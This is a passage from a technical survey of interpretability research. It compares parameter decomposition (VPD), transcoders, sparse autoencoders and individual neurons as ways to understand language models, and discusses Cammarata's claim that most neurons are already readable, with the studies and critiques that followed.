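Free removal rules this out, as a layer that passes two numbers on unchanged illustrates. Suppose its inputs are d₁, d₂ and d₃, and a decomposition has one part for each, which reads and writes along that direction. For the input d₁ = (1, 0), the first part alone gives the correct output, (1, 0). But the second part also reads −0.5 and contributes (0.25, −0.43), and the third contributes (0.25, 0.43). With all three parts left on, the output is (1.5, 0), which is 1.5 times the correct output. The decomposition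 therefore fails, even though it needs only one part per input. Two parts along the two axes pass the test, and adding a third does not help.

This argument does not cover feature absorption. Suppose a layer leaves the earlier directions f₁ ("starts with L") and f₂ ("lion") unchanged. It can be split into two parts that add up exactly to the original layer. One part reads along f₁ − f₂ and writes f₁, and the other reads along f₂ and writes f₁ + f₂. On "lamp", which has only f₁, the first part reads 1 and the second reads 0. On "lion", which has both directions at equal strength, the first reads 0 and the second reads 1. In each case, the part that reads 0 can be removed without changing the layer's output.

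If f₁ and f₂ had separate parts, "lion" would need both, so VPD's penalties favour the absorbed version. Both versions have two parts in total, so counting parts would not reveal the problem. Absorption works exactly only if "lion" never appears without its first letter and the two strengths are always equal, but the same was true of the SAE example.

### A small language model in about 10,000 parts

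Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They left out the matrices that convert tokens into activations and activations into predictions, and split the remaining 24 matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, into 38,912 rank-one parts. After training, 9,972 parts were in use, with an average of 205 active at each token position.

Many parts of the attention layers have recognizable roles. One in the second layer responds to the word "it", and another responds to words such as "there" and "it" that often come before a form of "to be". Two parts, one in the queries and one in the keys, direct attention to the previous token across several heads. SAEs and transcoders have had difficulty with computations that several heads share.

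To test for splitting, the researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original capacity. The number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 at all four sizes, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. These counts are lower than 9,972 because this test only counted parts that were active at least once per million tokens. In per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, by contrast, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

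This is good evidence that VPD does not fill spare capacity with ever narrower parts. But even the smallest run had room for about 19,000 parts, nearly three times as many as it used, so the test did not cover capacities that were too small. The parts may also have differed between runs, even though their number stayed constant.

The researchers therefore looked for parts whose output direction had an overlap above 0.5 with more than one part in a larger decomposition. This was true of 57 per cent of latents in the smaller per-layer transcoder and only 2.7 per cent of parts in the smallest VPD run. But VPD parts from different runs were generally not very similar, and a method that found completely new parts every time would also produce few parts that matched more than one other.

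In an earlier toy model experiment, SPD produced too many parts when the penalty on importance was high, which seemed to contradict the claim that parameter decomposition avoids splitting. In the LessWrong post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers attribute this to a mathematical bug that allowed negative importance values. The paper reports that the splitting largely disappeared after they fixed the bug.

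### Comparison with transcoders on the same model

Bushnaq and colleagues measured readability by showing a language model several texts on which a part was active and one on which it was not, and asking it to find the intruder. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. VPD parts did about as well as the latents of ordinary transcoders, and better than latents of transcoders trained on the model's final predictions. To reach this level, the researchers had to ignore importance values below 0.1. They justify the cutoff by noting that it raises the model's loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

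VPD also initially seemed to give more accurate predictions than transcoders with the same number of active parts. But VPD is trained on the final predictions, while transcoders normally learn to imitate each layer separately. Training the transcoders on final predictions too eliminated VPD's advantage. With 16 latents active per layer, the best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

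The transcoders were much less reliable when the test conditions changed. Some had learned to read the original model's activations at every layer, and others to read activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. This table shows how much the loss rose when per-layer transcoders replaced all four MLPs:

| Training condition | Best result in the same condition | Range in the other condition |
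|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Activations with earlier errors | 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |

VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in both conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of imitating the MLPs. This is convincing because a faithful copy of an MLP should work on whatever activations it receives. A transcoder can therefore reach a low loss through a computation that the model does not perform. However, VPD had an advantage in this test because the random and adversarial removals in its training expose it to many different conditions.

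### How removable the parts are

With every part on, the decomposed model has a loss of 2.72, almost the same as the original's 2.71. Randomly removing unneeded parts raises it to 2.84, and keeping only the parts with nonzero importance raises it to 2.94. The researchers report that 27 per cent of the original training compute would have been enough to match the loss under random removal, and 8 to 12 per cent, depending on the cutoff, would have been enough to match the loss with only the important parts.

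This measure is severe because, late in training, a lot of compute produces only small improvements. Even with every part on, the figure is only 82 per cent. For comparison, replacing one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents gave 10 per cent, although the two models may not have used their training compute equally well.

The adversary found combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal makes the model much worse than random guessing. The damage, measured by KL divergence, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. KL divergence is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, and guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8. The argument against splitting assumes that such parts are safe to remove in any combination, so it holds only approximately for this model.

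Complete robustness may be too strict a requirement. Suppose 100 unneeded parts each shift an output by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards. Together the shifts cancel, but an adversary that removes only the downward ones shifts the output by 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want this to make all 100 parts count as important, so they make the adversary use the same removals for every passage in a batch, which forces it to find systematic flaws. The collapse after 320 steps happened even with this restriction. They think much better robustness is possible, but do not know how much is necessary.

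Milder interventions on single parts have worked as expected. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing the output direction of one part. However, ordinary fine-tuning did better, and they chose this example because few parts seemed to deal with emotion. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, reports that training through a single part specific to German worked better than the author's earlier selection.

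### Frequently used circuits and larger models

In a LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter worried that the paper's method, VPD, depends on each part mattering for only a few tokens, while the most important circuits, such as those that might support deception, could be in use much of the time. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find very common parts. For example, the two parts that attend to the previous token are important at more than 96 per cent of positions. But the researcher conceded that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every position, or always used them together.

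VPD therefore still relies on a form of activation sparsity. Bushnaq and colleagues say that parameter decomposition lets researchers learn the form of a network's computation from the network itself instead of guessing it. This partly answers Wentworth's objection, because the parts stay within the original architecture. But researchers still decide that parts should be rank-one and rarely needed, and these choices determine which of the many possible ways to write the weights as a sum they find.

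The announcement calls the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) provide some evidence against this in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three larger models. On Gemma 2 2B, VPD's parts scored 0.20 on a similar intruder test, the same as guessing. Their own method, which ties each part to a latent in a sparse dictionary of activations, scored 0.62. VPD's parts also tended to be active on the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for their method.

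Bushnaq and colleagues designed VPD to decompose all of a model's matrices together, and warn that several of its settings need extensive tuning for each new model. The poor scores may partly reflect these differences. Cao and colleagues argue that a weight matrix has too many possible decompositions, and that the model's activations are needed to choose between them. But their solution brings back a sparse dictionary and drops VPD's removal losses, which had mixed or negative effects in their tests. It therefore also loses the protection against splitting that free removal provides.

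### Whether there is one right set of parts

In an appendix, Bushnaq and colleagues compare decompositions of the small model that differ only in their random seed. For each part or latent, they found the most similar one in another run and averaged the overlaps:

| Method | Average best overlap |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions written to | 0.48 |
| VPD, directions read from | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole rank-one parts | 0.28 |
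| Per-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on each layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on each layer | 0.61 |

Before training, VPD's read and write directions had overlaps of only 0.13, so the trained runs do agree to some extent. But the average VPD part falls well short of the usual 0.7 threshold for a match. The overlap for whole parts is lower because it is the product of the read and write overlaps, so two overlaps of 0.5 give 0.25.

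Ordinary per-layer transcoders find similar latents from different seeds but split them as the dictionary grows, whereas VPD keeps a steady number of parts but finds different ones with each seed. Training on final predictions probably explains some of VPD's inconsistency, since it also made transcoders and, in earlier experiments, SAEs less consistent.

Some of the disagreement between runs could be harmless. If a mechanism needs several dimensions, a run can divide it along any axes, as SPD did with the block of 50 parts in the toy network. Grouping related parts should then make the runs agree more. When Bushnaq and colleagues tried this, the overlap rose only from 0.28 to 0.32, although they had not tuned the grouping carefully.

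In 2025, Braun and colleagues wrote that parts with their three properties would justify claiming to have found a network's mechanisms. But the 2026 paper, which has three of the same authors, leaves open whether a single correct decomposition exists, and a footnote adds that the question assumes networks beyond toy models have true mechanisms at all. Training may succeed so easily because many different settings of the weights solve the same problem. Similarly, many decompositions may be equally good and all faithful to the network.

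For this reason, they consider faithfulness a better goal than agreement between seeds. That is reasonable for someone who wants to edit a model or predict its behavior. But a natural feature cannot depend on the random initialization, so parts that vary between seeds could pass every removal test without being natural features.

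## Reading neurons directly, without a learned dictionary

Training fixes a network's neurons, and nobody has to learn a second set of parts to study them, so they stay the same when a researcher repeats the analysis. Most of the field stopped using neurons as its units because so many seemed polysemantic. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the evidence, some of which he had helped produce at OpenAI. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and describes the essay as a working hypothesis. He thinks that most neurons are readable as they are, and that researchers should therefore study the network itself rather than a second model that imitates it.

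### Two famous examples, read again

Much of the early case for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It contains the neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Elsewhere in the network, a car detector feeds into neurons that seem to detect dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah found this circuit in 2019 and concluded that the network was storing the car feature across unrelated neurons to save space.

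To see what a neuron detects, researchers often have a program adjust an artificial image to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account of the essay in the Chinese technology press, explains how this can mislead. The training photographs include so many cats and dogs that the artificial images fill with fur and whiskers, whether or not they help activate the neuron. Cammarata made the program follow the way real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked for what suppresses it most. He concluded that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, including foxes' faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round objects such as balls and wheels suppress it.

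The supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, and later layers use this signal to recognise both cars and dogs. If the network had stored the car feature across these neurons, some later neuron should recover it from their combined activity, but Cammarata found no such neuron. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

"V shape" is a better description than "cats or cars" because it also accounts for the fireboats. But the new readings only remove two well-known pieces of evidence for superposition, and they don't show that superposition is absent elsewhere.

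### Retraining the image model

InceptionV1's last layer was harder to interpret, and researchers could make sense of almost none of its neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture and says weak tools made the problem look worse. He trained new versions of the same size on the same data, adding improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In these versions, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

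He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network with too few neurons should represent unrelated features with the same neurons. The small versions instead had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, where larger versions had several neurons for specific cars. 雷峰网 describes an extreme test in which Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were readable, and one covered the curves that ten separate neurons had detected at different angles.

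The ten-neuron test is weaker evidence than it looks. In Elhage and colleagues' toy network, superposition appeared only when features were rare. Curves appear in almost every photograph, so the theory gives little reason to expect superposition in that layer. The small versions of the whole network are a better test because they have to distinguish many rare categories.

### Recursive generalization

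Cammarata accepts that some neurons respond to things that look unrelated. He explains most of these by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect something close to what it already detects, then something close to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron was polysemantic.

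A long chain of associations can connect almost anything, so a rater could probably link the contents of two neurons picked at random. 雷峰网 gives the example of a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers and extends to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Following neurons through training is a stricter test, because the links in a real chain have to appear in order. Cammarata reports that the pattern held everywhere he looked, including in the least readable neurons of the original InceptionV1 architecture. A comparison with randomly paired concepts would show how much of this pattern comes from how flexible the explanation is.

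### Neuron poles

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of its neuron poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. A ReLU neuron is never negative, but many current language models use a design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers:

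activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the layer's input, and g and u are two lists of weights. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones, so SiLU(g · x) works as a gate. The other factor, u · x, can be positive or negative. If g · x is 3, SiLU turns it into 2.86, and the activation is 5.7 when u · x is 2 and −5.7 when u · x is −2. If g · x is −3, the gate is nearly closed, and the activation stays within 0.3 of zero for both values of u · x.

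The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so its positive pole pushes the stream along w and its negative pole pushes it along −w.

Counting poles makes a network look more interpretable than counting neurons does, because a neuron whose positive pole responds to one thing and whose negative pole responds to something unrelated counts as two clean poles. If 90 per cent of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81 per cent of neurons would have two clean poles. Two unrelated features that share a neuron in opposite directions are also a mild form of superposition, because a layer could then hold up to twice as many features as neurons. This does little harm in practice, since a researcher only has to check the sign to tell the two features apart.

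### Where one job ends

Cammarata warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on several choices, especially the cutoff below which the audit ignores activations. For example, one neuron fires strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Raising the cutoff changes its classification from responding to several related topics to responding only to the Titanic. In smaller samples restricted to strong activations, he estimates that about 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

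The tools cause errors in the other direction too, making a neuron look less specific than it is. The Titanic neuron also seemed to fire on unrelated text, but in many of these cases the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding words. Cammarata included a number partly because early readers of the essay felt lost without one, and treats it as a rough guide.

In 2023, the median neuron in a one-layer model scored 0 for readability. The cutoff may explain part of the contrast with that result, because the 2023 rating covered weak activations as well as strong ones. Ignoring weak activations is reasonable only if the network doesn't depend on them.

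Cammarata and his colleagues tested this in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers set all but the strongest 7.8 per cent of the chosen experts' neurons to zero, the loss rose by 2.9 per cent.

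This drawback is modest but not negligible. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a 4.8 per cent rise was equivalent to losing almost three-quarters of the training compute.

Tigges and colleagues also traced which other parts of the network drive each neuron and which use its output, then grouped these circuits into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

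AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text, and was right 95 per cent of the time.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron undid 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
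- A model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "about sport" separates sports reports from random text. The second is harder because the description has to restore the model's predictions. Any readable result also needs a control, because people found random directions in BERT as readable as the model's own coordinates. Tigges and colleagues use random directions as the baseline in their analysis of modes.

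### Neurons and latents on the same task

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons directly with SAE latents. They used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where "the secretaries near the cars" should lead to "have" and not "has". For each kind of unit, they estimated how much every unit affected the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. They kept the units with the largest effects and fixed all the others at their average activations. They measured the result by its faithfulness:

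faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

Each term is the score difference between the right and wrong verbs, and "nothing" means that every unit is ablated. If the difference is 4 for the full model, 3.8 for the circuit and 0 with every unit ablated, faithfulness is 0.95.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and circuits of SAE latents were no sparser. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the MLP's output, after its second multiplication, instead of its neurons. Circuits in those coordinates were about 100 times as large. A more accurate way to estimate each unit's effect removed the rest of the SAEs' advantage. This correction does not affect the one-layer study by Bricken and colleagues, who used the neurons themselves.

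The Llama SAEs came from LlamaScope, whose latents had unusually weak effects in the ablation tests by Cho and colleagues, so better SAEs might have performed better. But Arora and colleagues report supporting results on two Gemma models with a different collection of SAEs. Neurons also have the advantage of leaving no reconstruction error, which an SAE circuit may need to include as an extra part that nobody can interpret.

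A small set of neurons is not necessarily easy to interpret, and verb agreement is a simple task. Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step, and changing their activations changed the answer. The model therefore sometimes represented a state with a group of neurons rather than a single one.

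### What a neuron contributes

Most descriptions of neurons cover only what makes them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automatically generated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

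A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so a neuron that helped store two unrelated concepts would add both whenever it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. This is the most direct evidence against heavy superposition in neurons, although it doesn't rule out neurons that contribute a different concept at each pole.

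It also doesn't show that the contributions are natural concepts. The neuron for "John" is in a late layer, where the model prepares to output a word, and the Gospel's author and a password cracker share that word only by coincidence.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts were less concentrated, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

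### Larger models need more neurons

Goodfire measured sparsity in one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. These are the results for four families of ordinary, dense models:

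| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in every family, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold.

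Keeping a larger number of neurons does not make each one less readable, since a larger model may recognise more in every token. The share of neurons kept is a bigger problem for Cammarata. If a model keeps 21.5 per cent of its neurons on each token, the average neuron is kept on 21.5 per cent of tokens. Very few of those tokens can have anything to do with a topic as narrow as the Titanic. Unless a minority of neurons account for most of this activity, dense models depend on many of the weak activations that a description based on strong ones leaves out. Tigges and colleagues, by contrast, found that neurons had most of their influence in the top and bottom 3 per cent of their activations.

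inneratom-ai also questions the figure for Goodfire's model. One of the model's experts is active on every token, and the original test left it untouched. Counting it raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8 to about 18 per cent, though ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12 per cent.

The router may also make the neurons look more selective than they are, because it sends each expert a particular selection of tokens, and a neuron that receives only similar tokens looks selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. This may not be true of Goodfire's model, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

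### Doubts about the larger claim

*Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised the essay and that another OpenAI researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. Other specialists were less impressed. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts, who had also criticised SAEs, considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the leading models' workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the field's overall position.

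Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, that he was not offering a full solution, and that it remained unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The companion paper came out three weeks later with measurements that partly answer Potts but do less to answer Hilton. Labeling every neuron would not explain how hundreds of thousands of them together produce a particular answer, so most of the computation could remain unexplained even if most neurons had a readable role.

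The results also depend on the text used in the tests. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for behaviour they did not expect, and suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail on these. This concern has some support from the experiments in which SAEs lacked a good latent for refusal until researchers trained them on chat conversations.

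### Whether latents are still closer to concepts

Gao's claim that SAE latents are closer than neurons to the true concepts now has much weaker support. It still holds for the one-layer model, but in Llama 3.1 8B, neurons made equally sparse circuits and rarely contributed unrelated concepts together. 雷峰网 reports that Cammarata found SAE features to be several times broader than the original neurons. Breadth may not be a flaw, since a detector for V shapes is also broad, but if it is, this finding would reverse Gao's claim for that network. A blind rating of latents and neuron poles from the same large model would be a fairer comparison.

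Neurons also seem about as useful in practice as SAEs, and they require no additional training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. SAEs have similarly performed worse than ordinary probes, and roughly matched a trained baseline for steering once researchers had better labels.

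Dictionaries may still be necessary for the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that transformers compress features in the stream but not in their MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference and the stream needs compression much more. Llama 3.1 8B fits this view, since its 459,000 neurons all write to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions and their vectors must therefore overlap. A researcher who could read the neurons would know what each MLP adds to the stream, but not how to separate everything the stream contains at a given point.

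### The architecture as an assumption

Cammarata's approach removes the assumptions that a dictionary adds, but the choice of architecture is also a simple inductive bias, because it affects how readable the neurons are. The nonlinear function encourages features to line up with neurons, which Arora and colleagues suggest is why circuits were so much smaller in neurons than in MLP outputs. Cammarata's image models provide stronger evidence that architecture matters. With the same size and training data, one architecture produced an almost unreadable last layer and another produced a readable one.

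An SAE describes a network that has already been trained, and its sparsity penalty can create latents with gaps that the network doesn't have, as in feature absorption. Neurons avoid this problem because the network computes with them, but they can still be artefacts of the architecture, which shapes the network itself. In Cammarata's image models, the single neuron for cars in a small network became several neurons for specific cars in a larger one, much as latents split in a larger dictionary. A natural feature should not depend on the network's size, unless the general and specific concepts are both natural and each network represents as much detail as it has room for.

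Engineers chose the improvements to InceptionV1 to help networks learn, and the readable neurons were a side effect. A commenter on Wentworth's post had suggested that we could recognize a correct constraint because it would help a network learn, or at least not hurt its performance.
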